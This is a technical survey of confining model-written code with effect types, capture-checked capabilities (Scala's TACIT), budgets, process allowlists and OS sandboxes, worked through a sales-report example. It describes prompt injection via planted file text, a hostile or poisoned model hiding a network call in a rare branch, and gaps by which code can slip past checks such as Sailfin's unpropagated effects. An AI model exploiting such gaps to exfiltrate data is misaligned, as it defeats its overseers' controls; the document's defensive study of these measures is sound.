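# Confining untrusted code with effect types, purity checks, budgets, process allowlists and operating-system sandboxes

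## What is being confined, and what do effects, capabilities and budgets mean?

Confining a program means running it so that it can reach only the files, network connections, other programs and machine resources that somebody has granted it. Operating-system designers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1970s. It now arises every day because language models write programs that computers run straight away. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for such code, describes coding assistants that may run install scripts, tests and generated snippets dozens of times a minute in a single task. Nobody can read code that fast, and asking the user to approve each step is of limited help. People who must approve constantly may come to approve without looking, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*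 warns.

Programmers and operators can instead use four kinds of control: types that record what a program may do, compile-time checks that part of the program only computes, numerical budgets, and operating-system sandboxes together with lists of the programs it may start.

### A small job and how it can go wrong

Suppose a user asks a model for a summary of last quarter's sales. The model writes a program that reads /data/sales.csv, adds up the figures and writes /out/report.md. The program also runs the version-control program git once to find out which revision of the data it is summarising. It does not need the network.

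The model may simply make a mistake. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues discuss a model-generated shell command meant to delete the directory that contains a script. When the user runs it from certain places, the step that works out the directory's name fails, and the command deletes everything the user has permission to write.

Prompt injection can cause the same damage in a different way. Text in the material a model reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a sales file may well have a column of customer comments where an attacker could plant such text, and the model may read a few rows before it writes the program. NVIDIA treats this as the primary threat to coding agents, and lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and agents' own instruction files among the places where attackers can plant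 the text.

The model or its supplier may also be hostile. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) allows for a compromised provider or a poisoned training set, either of which could lead to a program that hides a forbidden operation in a branch that no test runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about the cloud-hosted model behind an agent.

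A limit on what the program can do works the same way whichever of these has happened, so nobody has to diagnose the cause first. But the limit does not remove the cause. *L3M* (2026), a paper on a runtime for agents that extend themselves, claims only that confinement bounds the damage from a hijacked model, and states that it does not prevent the hijack. Confinement also does not make the report correct. A sales program can add up the wrong column without breaking any rule, and Odersky and colleagues list correctness among their non-goals.

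### What an ordinary script can reach

If the user starts the sales program from a terminal without special precautions, it runs with ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses that term for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix function open(). The caller names a file but presents no credential, and the permissions of the process's account determine whether the request succeeds.

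The sales program therefore has all the user's permissions. It can read the private keys in ~/.ssh and the access tokens that developers keep in .env files. It can also write to ~/.zshrc, whose commands the shell later runs automatically, change addresses in ~/.gitconfig so that data goes to an attacker, or leave a malicious copy of python in ~/.local/bin. NVIDIA names all of these as targets. Unless something blocks the network, the program can then send what it has found to any host. Lamprou and colleagues describe how the installation script in version 3.7.2 of eslint-scope, a JavaScript package, read access tokens from users' configuration files and sent them over the network, which required only ordinary user permissions.

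Producing a sales report requires none of this authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the standard statement of the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. Two more of their principles recur wherever people confine code. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means that access is denied unless a rule permits it. They favor this default because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access, which may never be noticed in normal use.

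Lex is a programming language whose function signatures declare effects. Its runtime lets an operator grant a program file reading and then list the readable paths. If the operator leaves the list empty, the grant covers every path on the machine. Comments in the source code describe this as intentional for trusted local use and as a "footgun" for anyone who builds the policy from untrusted input. The library includes a function that reports any grant left open this way.

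Miller and colleagues add that least privilege concerns who holds a permission as much as what it covers. Access control lists usually assign permissions to user accounts, which makes the sales program and the user's mail client the same subject. Least privilege needs limits that apply to a single run of a single program.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the user restricts the program's reach perfectly, it must still read the sales figures, and it may pass them on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. Lampson thought it was already known well enough how to keep the service away from everything the customer had not granted. The confinement problem is the remaining task of stopping the service from sending the customer's data to the service's owner. He pointed out that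 a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

In the running example, the user is the customer and the sales program is the service. The owner is whoever controls the model or whoever planted an instruction in the comments column.

Lampson listed ways a confined program could leak data. Some were obvious, such as writing to a file in the owner's directory or sending a message to the owner's process. More subtly, a service can encode data in the bill it produces, because the service's owner gets a copy. It can also signal by changing the speed of the machine, an example of what Lampson called a covert channel. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all these leaks, but he rejected that rule as impractical because even asking the operating system to open a file is a call. He instead proposed transitivity, which means that if a confined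 program calls a program the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. This rule applies directly to git in the example. The customer must also trust the operating system's supervisor, because nobody can confine it.

"Confinement" now means both limiting what a program can reach and stopping it from passing on what it has legitimately read. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the word only in the second sense. Lampson's problem also concerns only the unauthorised release of information, but Saltzer and Schroeder's list of security violations includes unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use as well. A sales program could commit any of these violations by sending the figures out, overwriting last year's report, or taking so much memory that nothing else runs.

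### Effects, purity, capabilities and budgets

An effect is anything a program does besides computing its result, such as reading a file, opening a connection or starting a process. Hu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for operations that change state outside the program, because they study irreversible device commands. The wider sense includes reads, which change nothing on the disk but may bring a secret into the program's memory. An effect system is the part of a type system that gives each expression an upper bound on the effects it may perform. The list of effects in a function's type is its effect set, which some languages call an effect row. If the checker is sound, a function can write files only if its effect set includes file writing, and even then it might never write one.

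A function is pure when its effect set is empty. In the sales program, the code that adds up rows already in memory can be pure, but the code that opens the CSV file cannot. Languages differ on whether a pure function may throw an exception or loop forever. It may do both in the subset of Scala that Odersky and colleagues use for agents' code. They judged a ban on exceptions impractical because even ordinary operations such as division can throw them, so their runtime catches exceptions and turns them into failure values. A program can benefit from purity without being pure throughout. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets generated code do any computation that has no side effects and applies its policies to the rest.

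A capability is an unforgeable program value that lets its holder use a particular resource. *LACUNA* (2026), a paper on agents whose generated code fills gaps in a larger program, gives a file handle, a network socket and a logger as examples. Code can perform the corresponding effect only while it holds a reference to the capability, so a function that never received a handle for /out cannot write there. A type can also record the set of capabilities a value may retain, called the value's capture set. Unix-like systems use "capability" differently, to mean a privilege flag on a process. Miller and colleagues give the example of CAP_CHOWN, which lets a process change the ownership of any file on the system.

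A budget is a numerical limit on use. A declared budget is written in the program or its types, and a tool checks it before the program runs. A metered budget relies on counting use while the program runs. Lex adds up the budgets functions declare in their signatures and refuses to start the program if the total exceeds the operator's ceiling. According to its source comments, it also checks use as calls happen. Wang and Zheng use metered budgets, for instance by counting the processes a program creates.

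A process allowlist lists the other programs that a program may start, which in the example is only git. A sandbox is a boundary around a running process. An operating system, a virtual machine or a language runtime can enforce this boundary.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and it varies considerably between controls. Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, their capability library, the runtime that executes the checked code and, optionally, a local model that handles secret text. Wang and Zheng trust the Linux kernel, their own supervising process and the agent software around it. *L3M* includes in its trusted base the person who writes the initial grant of authority and answers requests for review. People often leave this person out, even though the policy depends on their judgment.

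### Four questions about an operation

A control may determine which operations a program can perform, on which objects, how much, and with what data. For example, "may write files" specifies the operation, "only under /out" specifies the objects, and "at most ten times" specifies the amount.

The question of data is different because the answer depends on where the bytes came from. Odersky and colleagues object to ordinary permission rules because an agent might read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with each step permitted on its own. *L3M* acknowledges this weakness in its own design, where an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. Saltzer and Schroeder called controls on how data is used after it has been read "strings on information", and in 1975 found them rare and incomplete.

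A program can pass all of these tests and still do the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues imagine a disk driver that receives a request to write at block 100 and proposes to write at block 200. The data comes from an authorised buffer and 200 is a legal address, so permission checks allow the write. Catching the error requires comparing the proposal with the original request, which takes a specification of the driver's job as well as a list of permissions.

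### Four moments at which a control can act

Suppose the sales program takes the name of its output file from a column in the CSV. A tool can first examine the source and reject language features that would bypass the type system. Odersky and colleagues forbid unchecked type casts and runtime reflection, among other things, which leaves a safe subset of the language. The compiler's type check can then establish that the program may write files but can never open a connection. This result holds for every input, and a program that fails the check never starts. But the compiler cannot determine whether the output file will be under /out, because the program reads the file's name from the CSV only when it runs.

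The name exists once the program requests the write, so the library that carries out the request can compare the path with the grant. The library of Odersky and colleagues throws an exception if the path falls outside the permitted directory. Last, the kernel receives a system call, the request by which any process asks the operating system to act. A check here applies whatever language the program uses, and it applies to git as well. NVIDIA stresses this advantage because an application cannot monitor a subprocess after starting it, while operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox.

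Wang and Zheng decide whether to allow an operation at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible, and refuse it if no such point exists. They use this principle to choose between rules that the kernel can enforce alone and decisions that need a supervising process during the run, but it also applies well to the compiler. An early check adds no overhead during the run and stops a bad program before it is partway through its work.

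Hu and colleagues would rely less on early checks. They argue that when the generator is hostile and effects are irreversible, the system must decide whether to allow each effect at the moment the program attempts it, because a proof about a program fails silently if the compiler has a bug or the code that runs is not the code that was checked. Their position paper has no implementation or measurements, and they accept that a system verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would not need the later check. Few systems come close to that, so it seems sensible to repeat at run time any check whose failure would do serious harm.

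### The policy for the sales program

The user grants the sales program the following and refuses everything else.

| Rule | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read files under /data | Which operation, which objects | Every other file in /data |
| Write files under /out | Which operation, which objects | Overwriting an older report |
| Start git, once | Which operation, which object, how much | The arguments that git receives |
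| No network | Which operation | Data that leaves later, inside the report |
| At most 10 file writes | How much | The size of each write |
| 5 seconds of processor time | How much | Waiting indefinitely without computing |
| 256 MB of memory | How much | Use of disk space |

These rules resemble current advice. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) recommends running model-written engineering scripts in a container or virtual machine that has no network access by default, can write only to a scratch area for each job, and has quotas on processor time, memory and elapsed time. The quota on elapsed time would close the gap in the sixth row.

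The policy is looser than least privilege requires, since the job needs only one input file and one output file. Policies tend to be loose in this way because people grant access to directories more readily than to single files. The rules also don't limit what the program does with the data it can read. If /data also holds a customer list, the program can copy it into the report without breaking any rule.

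The trusted base here consists of the user who wrote the policy, the compiler, the runtime with its libraries, and the kernel. The model, the program text and the contents of the CSV file are untrusted. Git is harder to classify because it isn't malicious itself, but it acts on arguments and configuration files that an attacker may have written.

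## How does a type checker work out what a program may do?

The policy for the sales program lets it read files, write files and start git, but not use the network. Before the program starts, a type checker with an effect system can test whether it needs any other kind of operation. The checker works out which effects each expression in the source text could have, then compares the result for the whole program with what the user allows. It never runs the program, so it treats a branch that executes once a year the same way as one that executes every time.

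### The judgement and its rules

An ordinary type checker derives judgements such as "1 + 2 has type Int", or in general "expression e has type T". An effect system derives "expression e has type T and effect set E", written e : T ! E, where E is an upper bound on what running e may do. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987), a doctoral thesis at MIT, uses an exclamation mark for effects, as do some recent languages.

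A program can hold a function without calling it, so the checker stores the effects of the function's body in the function's type. For example, readFile has type String →{read} String, which means it takes and returns a string, and may read files when the program calls it. Lucassen called these stored effects latent.

Four rules cover most of a simple program:

```
Primitive     readFile : String →{read} String  !  {}

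Sequence      if    e1 : T1 ! E1   and   e2 : T2 ! E2
              then  (e1; e2) : T2  !  E1 ∪ E2

Definition    if    body : T2 ! E,  assuming x : T1
              then  (fun x => body) : T1 →E T2  !  {}

Application   if    f : T1 →E T2 ! E1   and   a : T1 ! E2
              then  f(a) : T2  !  E1 ∪ E2 ∪ E
```

The designers of a language or library label its primitive operations with their effects by hand, and the checker uses those labels without checking them. Mentioning readFile without calling it does nothing, so that expression has an empty effect set. A sequence has the effects of both its parts. Defining a function doesn't run it, so the definition rule gives the definition an empty effect set and records the body's effects on the arrow of the function's type. These are the function's latent effects. Under the application rule, a call has the function's latent effects, plus any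 effects of evaluating the function expression and the argument.

A conditional has the effects of its test and both branches. Lucassen notes that this rule is conservative because it treats both branches as if they always run. He considered effects that depend on the value of the test but did not pursue them.

### The sales program, line by line

Suppose the library has four primitives: readFile with the label read, writeFile with write, runProgram with spawn, and httpPost with net. The model writes this program:

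```
fun main() {
  let text   = readFile("/data/sales.csv")
  let report = summarise(text)
  let rev    = runProgram("git", revisionQuery)
  writeFile("/out/report.md", report ++ rev)
}
```

The function summarise splits the text into rows, adds up a column and formats the totals. It calls only functions with empty effect sets, so the definition rule gives it the type String →{} String. It may still throw an exception if a row contains a malformed number, because these four labels don't cover exceptions.

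| Expression | Effects the call releases | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| readFile("/data/sales.csv") | read | {read} |
| summarise(text) | none | {read} |
| runProgram("git", revisionQuery) | spawn | {read, spawn} |
| writeFile("/out/report.md", …) | write | {read, spawn, write} |

The definition rule gives main the type →{read, spawn, write}. The user allows exactly these three effects, so the program passes. The label spawn covers only starting git. The checker doesn't have git's source code, so it derives nothing about what git does.

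### A hidden network call

Now suppose the model writes summarise differently:

```
fun summarise(text) {
  if rareCondition(text) then httpPost(address, text) else ()
  formatTotals(text)
}
```

On ordinary data this version returns the same report as the first, so a test would probably not expose the call to httpPost, but the checker finds it. Applying httpPost has the effect net. The conditional therefore has that effect too, even though its other branch does nothing, and so does the sequence that contains it. The definition rule then records net in the function's type, which becomes String →{net} String.

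Where the error appears depends on what the program declares. If summarise has a signature with an empty effect set, the checker rejects the function itself. If it has no signature, the checker accepts the function and counts its net effect at the second line of main, where main calls it. The total for main becomes {read, net, spawn, write}, and the comparison with the allowed set fails.

The model can't avoid this by moving the call. If it stores a function that calls httpPost in a list, the type of the list's elements includes net, and any code that calls an element gains that effect. Lucassen designed his system so that a subroutine's effects reach every point that may call it, even if the subroutine is passed as a parameter or compiled separately. If the program defines a function that calls httpPost but never calls that function, main's effect set doesn't change, which is correct because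 the function never runs.

The type checker must compare the program's effects with a set that the user chose, because a model that writes `main`'s signature can declare `net` in it, and the signature will then match the body.

### Functions that call their arguments

Consider a function that calls its argument two times:

```
fun twice(f) { f(); f() }
```

The checker has to give f a type without knowing what callers will pass. If it assumes that f has no effects, it must refuse twice(sayHello), where sayHello prints a line. If it assumes that f may do anything, it must assume the same of twice, even when a caller passes a pure function. *Customizable Gradual Polymorphic Effects for Scala* (Toro and Tanter, 2015) describes the same problem for map, which applies a function to each element of a list. Without a more precise way to describe map's effects, a checker must assume that map may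 have any effect and reject harmless uses of it in code that has to be pure.

Effect polymorphism solves this by putting an effect variable in the type of twice, which becomes ∀ε. (() →ε) →ε. For any effect set ε, calling twice on a function with latent effects ε has effects ε. Passing sayHello sets ε to the effect of printing, and passing a pure function sets it to the empty set. Lucassen's example was a function that composes its argument with itself, as in f(f(x)). Its effects are ε combined with ε, which is ε.

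An effect set doesn't show how many times an effect happens, so a program that starts git once has the same effect set, {spawn}, as one that starts it a thousand times. Enforcing the "once" in the user's policy requires a numeric limit, which a budget can supply.

### Inference, subsumption and handlers

Programmers don't have to write out all these sets. Talpin and Jouvelot, in *Polymorphic type region and effect inference*, define reconstruction as automatically determining the types and effects of a program's expressions. In Koka, a research language by Daan Leijen at Microsoft Research, a function that squares an integer gets the inferred type int → total int, where total means no effects. If the programmer adds a print statement, the inferred type changes to int → io int. Inference is convenient when a model writes the code, because the user can read the set for main without relying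 on the model's annotations. Somebody still has to compare that set with a limit before any effect is forbidden.

Subsumption lets code with a smaller effect set be used where a larger one is allowed. A pure function can run inside a function that writes files, and a function that only reads can be used where both reading and writing are allowed. The rule reverses for parameters. A function that accepts only pure callbacks cannot replace one that must accept callbacks with the `net` (network) effect, because it might run them where only pure code is allowed.

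An effect handler intercepts an operation and determines what happens instead, which can remove an effect from the set. Catching an exception is a familiar example. Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, gives catch a type that allows the protected code to throw, but the whole expression can throw only if the handler does. In the sales program, a handler for read could supply the CSV text from memory during a test, and the label read would then disappear from the resulting set. If the handler opened the real file, the label would remain because the handler itself would perform a read.

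Koka also drops effects that no other code can observe. Leijen shows a Fibonacci function that updates two variables in a loop. The variables never leave the function, so the checker infers the effect `total` for the function.

### What soundness guarantees

An effect system is sound if, whenever the checker derives e : T ! E, the set E contains every effect of running e that nothing inside e handles or hides. For confinement, this means that if net is not in E, no run of e opens a connection, whatever the input.

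The usual way to prove this is to follow the program as it runs. Lucassen models a computation as a series of small steps, each of which replaces part of the program with something simpler. He argues that no step enlarges the effect set. If a program is about to make a network call, the set at that step must contain net, so the original set must have contained it too. When only a value remains, the set is empty. He outlines most of his proofs in some detail, but warns that they aren't always rigorous.

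Leijen proves stronger results for particular effects in Koka. If an expression's type lacks exn, the label for exceptions, evaluation never ends in an uncaught exception. If it lacks div, the label for code that may run forever, evaluation terminates. These theorems cover a small core language whose only effects are exceptions, non-termination and changes to memory. Extending them to files and networks is straightforward in principle, but assumes that every primitive has the right label. If a library author mistakenly gives httpPost an empty effect set, the checker accepts the second version of summarise as pure. Toro and Tanter note that Koka and the effect checker for Scala both let programmers deliberately bypass the check. A guarantee against hostile code must rule out such bypasses.

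A sound checker can list effects that never occur. Toro and Tanter give the example of mapping print over a list. The checker assigns the input/output effect even if the list is empty and nothing prints. The sales program would also fail the check if its network call were behind a debugging switch that is always off. Any sound checker will reject some harmless programs, because whether a program ever reaches a given line is undecidable in general.

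Toro and Tanter report that such cases are frequent in practice, and they offer a compromise called gradual checking. The programmer marks an expression's effects as unknown, and the compiler accepts it and inserts a check just before each operation that might exceed what the surrounding code allows. An empty list then causes no error, while a forbidden operation fails when the program reaches it. This is sound, but the program may fail partway through its work. Strict rejection is probably more acceptable for code from a model than for code from people, since the model can easily try again.

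### From parallel computers to Koka

*Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (Gifford and Lucassen, 1986) introduced effect types to combine code with and without side effects in one language, not to confine programs. In his 1987 thesis, supervised by Gifford, Lucassen wanted compilers to determine when two expressions could safely run in parallel or out of order, and when a stored result could replace a repeated call. Existing analyses needed a complete record of which procedures call which, but a compiler generally can't work that out in advance if programs pass procedures around as values. Lucassen therefore had programmers declare latent effects at certain points, so that the compiler could verify effects instead of estimating them as earlier compilers had.

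The 1986 system had a small, fixed set of effect classes and allowed variables only for types. The thesis added variables for effects and for regions, which are named groups of memory locations. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) then presented this polymorphic approach in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*.

Tate and Leijen (2010) wrote that most effect systems still served optimisation inside compilers, and they designed a forerunner of Koka for programmers to read and write directly. Their design used subset constraints between effects, which Leijen later found often became quite complex. He also rejected a union operator in types, because the equation μ1 ∪ μ2 = {read, write} alone doesn't determine whether μ1 is {read}, {write} or both.

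Koka uses rows instead. A row lists some effect labels and may end in a variable that stands for any other effects. For example, readFile has the row ⟨read | μ1⟩ and writeFile has ⟨write | μ2⟩. Koka's application rule requires the function, its argument and the call to have the same row. The checker can make the two rows equal by setting μ1 to ⟨write | μ3⟩ and μ2 to ⟨read | μ3⟩, which gives ⟨read, write | μ3⟩ and ⟨write, read | μ3⟩. These match without a union because the order of labels doesn't matter.

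Koka's rows may also contain the same label more than once, so ⟨exn, exn⟩ differs from ⟨exn⟩. This gives the checker a unique answer when it must match ⟨exn | μ⟩ with ⟨exn⟩, because μ has to be empty. If duplicates merged, μ could also be ⟨exn⟩.

A Koka type cannot directly express "any effect except the network". The programmer has to list every allowed effect in a closed row, which is a row with no variable at the end. Leijen regards this as less modular, but it may be an advantage for untrusted code because it matches Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for denying whatever a rule does not permit. In one of Leijen's examples, which comes close to confinement, a function splits a web application into a server part and a client part and gives each a closed row. The compiler then rejects client code that calls a server-only function, even through a long chain of library calls.

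He also reports that in a complete Markdown processor written in Koka, the checker inferred that almost all functions were total, and only a handful of driver functions had outside effects. But Koka's io label in that paper covers any kind of input or output, so a user who wanted to allow file access but forbid network access would need finer labels.

### AILANG's two gates

AILANG is a recent language that its developers intend for code written by models. According to its documentation page *Effect System*, a function lists its effects after the return type, as in `! {IO, FS}`, where IO means console input and output and FS means the file system. The compiler rejects a function that calls `readFile` without declaring FS. The operator must also grant effects at launch. The sales program without its git step would declare FS, and the operator would start it with `ailang run --caps FS`. AILANG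 calls these grants capabilities, but they are permissions for a whole run, not values that code passes around.

The launch gate guards against a model that writes its own permissions. If the model adds a hidden network call and leaves Net out of the signatures, the program doesn't compile. If it declares Net all the way up to main, the program compiles, but the run fails because the operator granted only FS. The operator doesn't have to read the code in either case. But AILANG also accepts `--caps ALL`, which the documentation says is for development only, and an operator who uses it removes the launch gate.

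The git step has no obvious counterpart, because the documentation lists effects for the console, files, the clock, the network and environment variables, but none for starting another program.

AILANG shows that a small project can combine the two gates, but it doesn't show that they stop attacks. Ted Neward's profile of the language, last modified in June 2026, listed version 0.20.1, 110 releases and 26 stars on GitHub. According to the profile, AI agents write the compiler, which is part of the trusted base. The project's benchmark runs 33 tasks across eight models on every release, but it appears to measure how well models program in AILANG. A test of confinement would need programs written to get past the gates. Development continues, and the README of AILANG World, which AILANG (2026) published in August, describes a system in which agents propose changes as pure AILANG functions for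 a verifier to check.

### Whether effects propagate through calls

Everything so far depends on the application rule. Sailfin, another small language with effects in its signatures, does not yet enforce it. *The Effect System*, an introductory page on Sailfin, explains that the compiler checks only functions that perform an effectful operation directly. In its example, the function `fetch_data` declares `![net]`, and the function `process` calls `fetch_data` but declares only `![io]`. The compiler accepts both, and the page describes an error for `process` as future behaviour. The page also states that a function without `![net]` certainly cannot send data over the network, but under the checks it describes, `process` can do so by calling `fetch_data`.

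In the sales program, the model could put the network call in a helper with an accurate `![net]` signature, and main's signature would still show only `![io]`. Anyone who read only main's signature would wrongly conclude that the program doesn't use the network.

Sailfin's specification, *Effect System*, gives a different account, in which a function must now declare every effect of the functions it imports and calls, and the compiler reports a violation as error E0402. This account is probably the newer of the two, but the checking it describes still has gaps. The compiler does not yet check calls written as `mod.fn()`, it has no detector for random numbers or graphics processors, and an environment variable can turn the errors off during builds. A user can test any such language by writing a function that calls another, giving the called function a forbidden effect, and seeing whether the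 compiler rejects the caller.

### What "file access" leaves out

In AILANG, `readFile` and `writeFile` carry the same `FS` label, so an operator who lets a program read the sales figures also lets it overwrite files. Finer labels can separate reading from writing. Sailfin plans names such as `io.fs.read`, and Toro and Tanter let programmers define their own hierarchy, in which printing to standard output is a kind of output and output is a kind of input/output. But labels for operations, however fine, don't distinguish reading `/data/sales.csv` from reading the files in `~/.ssh`.

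Lucassen faced the same problem with memory. He gave each effect a sort, such as reading or writing, and an extent, the region it touches. Two expressions that write to different regions don't interfere. Programmers choose a region when they allocate memory, and the compiler can follow it from there, but it cannot follow a file path that the program takes from the CSV during the run. *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a version of Scala whose types record the particular capabilities a value may hold.

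The label also doesn't identify the data involved. A program that reads the sales file and writes the totals to the report has the effect set {read, write}, and so does a program that reads a private key and writes the key to the report.

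## How do capabilities tracked in types hold back code written by a model?

If a program needs an object capability for each file it uses, its type can name those capabilities and so identify the files, which an effect label cannot do. Odersky and colleagues trace object capabilities to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who introduced capabilities in 1966, and to Mark Miller, who refined the idea in his 2006 doctoral thesis.

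Suppose the sales program saves its report with `writeFile(path, text)`. Code with the effect label `write` can call this function with any path, including `~/.zshrc`. If the code instead receives an object `out` that stands for `/out/report.md`, it can save the report by calling `out.write(text)`. The caller chooses the file by passing the object, which permits operations on that file only. The code can't turn the string `"~/.zshrc"` into another object of the same kind.

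### Capture sets

The operating systems Hydra and Fuchsia, the CHERI hardware design and the programming languages E and Joe-E all use capabilities, but Odersky and colleagues point out that these systems rely only on run-time mechanisms. If types don't track capabilities, a function of type String → Unit could do nothing, or it could hold a file handle from the code surrounding its definition.

Scala 3, a general-purpose language, has an experimental feature called capture checking that tells them apart. The compiler adds a capture set to each type:

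```
val out = File("/out/report.md")     // a capability
val log = Logger(out)                // type Logger^{out}

(s: String) => s.length              // type String -> Int
(s: String) => out.write(s)          // type String ->{out} Unit
(s: String) => log.log(s)            // type String ->{log} Unit
```

The first function captures no capabilities, so Scala writes its type with a plain arrow. The second captures `out` because its body uses it. The third captures the logger, which counts as a capability because it holds a file. A type with a double arrow, such as `String => Unit`, covers functions that may capture any capability. The compiler infers which capabilities each function captures and checks them against the types the programmer declared.

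Capture sets are upper bounds, like effect sets, but their members are program variables rather than kinds of operation. If a function's type lists the file `out` and no network object, the function can use that one file but cannot open a connection.

The type contains the name `out` but not the path, so a reader has to find the line that created the object to learn the path. The type also doesn't separate reading from writing if the object has methods for both. A library author can separate them by defining one type for read-only handles and another for writable ones.

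Passing capabilities between functions can become tedious. In a traditional capability language, the host passes every capability to the program's entry point, and each function passes on whatever the functions it calls need. Scala reduces this work by allowing implicit parameters, which the compiler fills in from the surrounding code, and global capabilities, such as a console object. Traditional systems have to forbid global capabilities. Scala can permit them because capture checking includes a global object in the capture set of any function that uses it, so code can't use the object to get around the rules.

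### Why a file handle cannot leave its block

Access to files should end when the task that needed it ends. The library of Odersky and colleagues provides file access through a function that takes a block of code:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

It creates a FileSystem capability for the directory root, passes it to the block, and invalidates it when the block returns. The block's result, of type T, becomes the result of the whole call. A program could try to keep its access by returning a function that uses the capability later:

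```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("/data/sales.csv").read()
}
later()
```

The inner function uses `fs`, so its type is `->{fs} String`. The compiler has to find a type `T` that fits this result. `T` belongs to the code outside the block, where the variable `fs` doesn't exist, so `T` can't refer to it. But a type that omits `fs` would be wrong, because the function uses it. No valid `T` exists, so the compiler rejects the program.

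The same reasoning applies if the program puts the handle in a list or an object, or assigns it to a variable outside the block. It also covers individual files, because fs.access returns a file handle whose type captures fs. In one test run reported by Odersky and colleagues, a model wrote a block that returned a list of file handles, and the compiler rejected it.

A program may return the file's text from the block, because a plain string holds no capability. Code outside the block can then use the text anywhere a string is accepted. Lifetime control prevents later access to the file, but it doesn't restrict data the program has already read.

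Ordinary programmers benefit from the same check. Scala's documentation introduces capture checking with a function that opens a log file, runs an operation and closes the file. The operation might try to log after the file has closed. The documentation also warns that the feature is still "highly experimental and unstable", which matters more when security depends on it than when it only catches logging bugs.

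### From submitted code to execution

Odersky and colleagues built these ideas into TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a server that runs code for AI agents. An agent submits Scala code through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use TACIT without modification.

The server puts the declarations of its capability library before the snippet and gives both to the Scala compiler. The compiler checks types and capture sets in safe mode, which limits a program to the language's safe subset, according to Scala's *Safe Mode*. If the check fails, none of the snippet runs, and the server returns the error messages so the model can try again.

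If a snippet passes, it runs in a REPL, an interactive interpreter that can keep variables from one snippet to the next. When the snippet uses a file, starts a process or opens a connection, the library checks the path, command or host and then performs the operation. The output goes back to the agent.

For the sales program, a model might submit this:

```
val text = requestFileSystem("/data") {
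  access("/data/sales.csv").read()
}
val rev = requestExecPermission(Set("git")) {
  execOutput("git", revisionQuery)
}
requestFileSystem("/out") {
  access("/out/report.md").write(summarise(text) + rev)
}
```

The compiler ensures that the program uses each capability only inside its own block. The library ensures at run time that paths stay under the directory named in the block. But the model wrote the strings "/data" and "/out", and a hostile model could name a larger directory, so the user or operator has to set the outer limit.

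lampepfl's *TACIT*, an early README from the Scala group at EPFL in Lausanne, describes no options for the operator to limit directories or hosts. A later README, reproduced in Glama's *TACIT*, describes several operator-set limits. Any directory a program requests must lie within roots chosen by the operator, by default the server's working directory. Commands and hosts must be on both the operator's list and the program's, but if the operator sets no list of hosts, only the program's host list applies.

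The standard library also doesn't match the sales policy exactly. A FileSystem capability permits reading, writing and deletion, so the first block could overwrite the sales data. The permission for git doesn't limit the program to one call, and git itself runs outside the type system. If the agent keeps its ordinary tools for files, shell commands and the network, it can do the same work without submitting any Scala, so lampepfl recommends disabling those tools.

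### Data that a program can use but not reveal

A snippet's output normally goes back to the model that wrote it, which may run on a supplier's servers. If the customer comments in sales.csv are confidential, printing one sends it to the supplier. Odersky and colleagues observe that an operating-system sandbox around the agent doesn't prevent this, because it permits both reading the file and contacting the model.

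TACIT handles such data with a wrapper type called Classified. The operator marks certain paths as classified, and the library returns the contents of files under those paths inside the wrapper. The method that matters most is map:

```
class Classified[T] {
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
}
```

It applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The plain arrow means that the function's capture set must be empty. Suppose the operator has marked both /data and /out as classified. Inside suitable file-system blocks, the program can then be:

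```
val text   = readClassified("/data/sales.csv")
val report = text.map(summarise)
writeClassified("/out/report.md", report)
```

A version of `summarise` that only computes has type `String -> String`, so `map` accepts it. A version that posts the text to a server needs a `Network` capability, so its type is something like `String ->{net} String`, and the compiler rejects it.

Printing also needs a capability. In one test run, a model read a GitHub key from a classified file and called println on it inside map. The compiler reported that the function passed to map captured a capability, where map required a pure function. A program can't get around this by requesting file access inside map, because requestFileSystem requires a capability for input and output, which a pure function doesn't have.

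TACIT has two output channels so that the user can still see the result. If the program prints `report`, the normal channel returns only the text `Classified(****)` to the model, while the secure channel sends the actual report to the user's terminal. For ordinary values, both channels carry the same text. If the user asks for the report's length in a later turn, the model can write code that computes it with `map` and prints it, again without learning the number.

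Some tasks require a language model to read the confidential text. TACIT provides a function called chat that lets the program send the text to a second model, which the user trusts and which typically runs locally. The reply stays in the wrapper. Calling chat requires no capability, so a program can call it even inside map. The type checker cannot verify that the service behind chat does not store the text or pass it on. The operator configures the service's address, and if that address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider receives the confidential text.

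The later README adds another permitted way to send classified data out. According to Glama, a program may send classified values to an allowed host in a request header or body, so an agent can authenticate with a key it never sees. But protecting confidential data then depends partly on the list of allowed hosts. According to the README, if an operator leaves that list unset, the program can choose where classified data may go.

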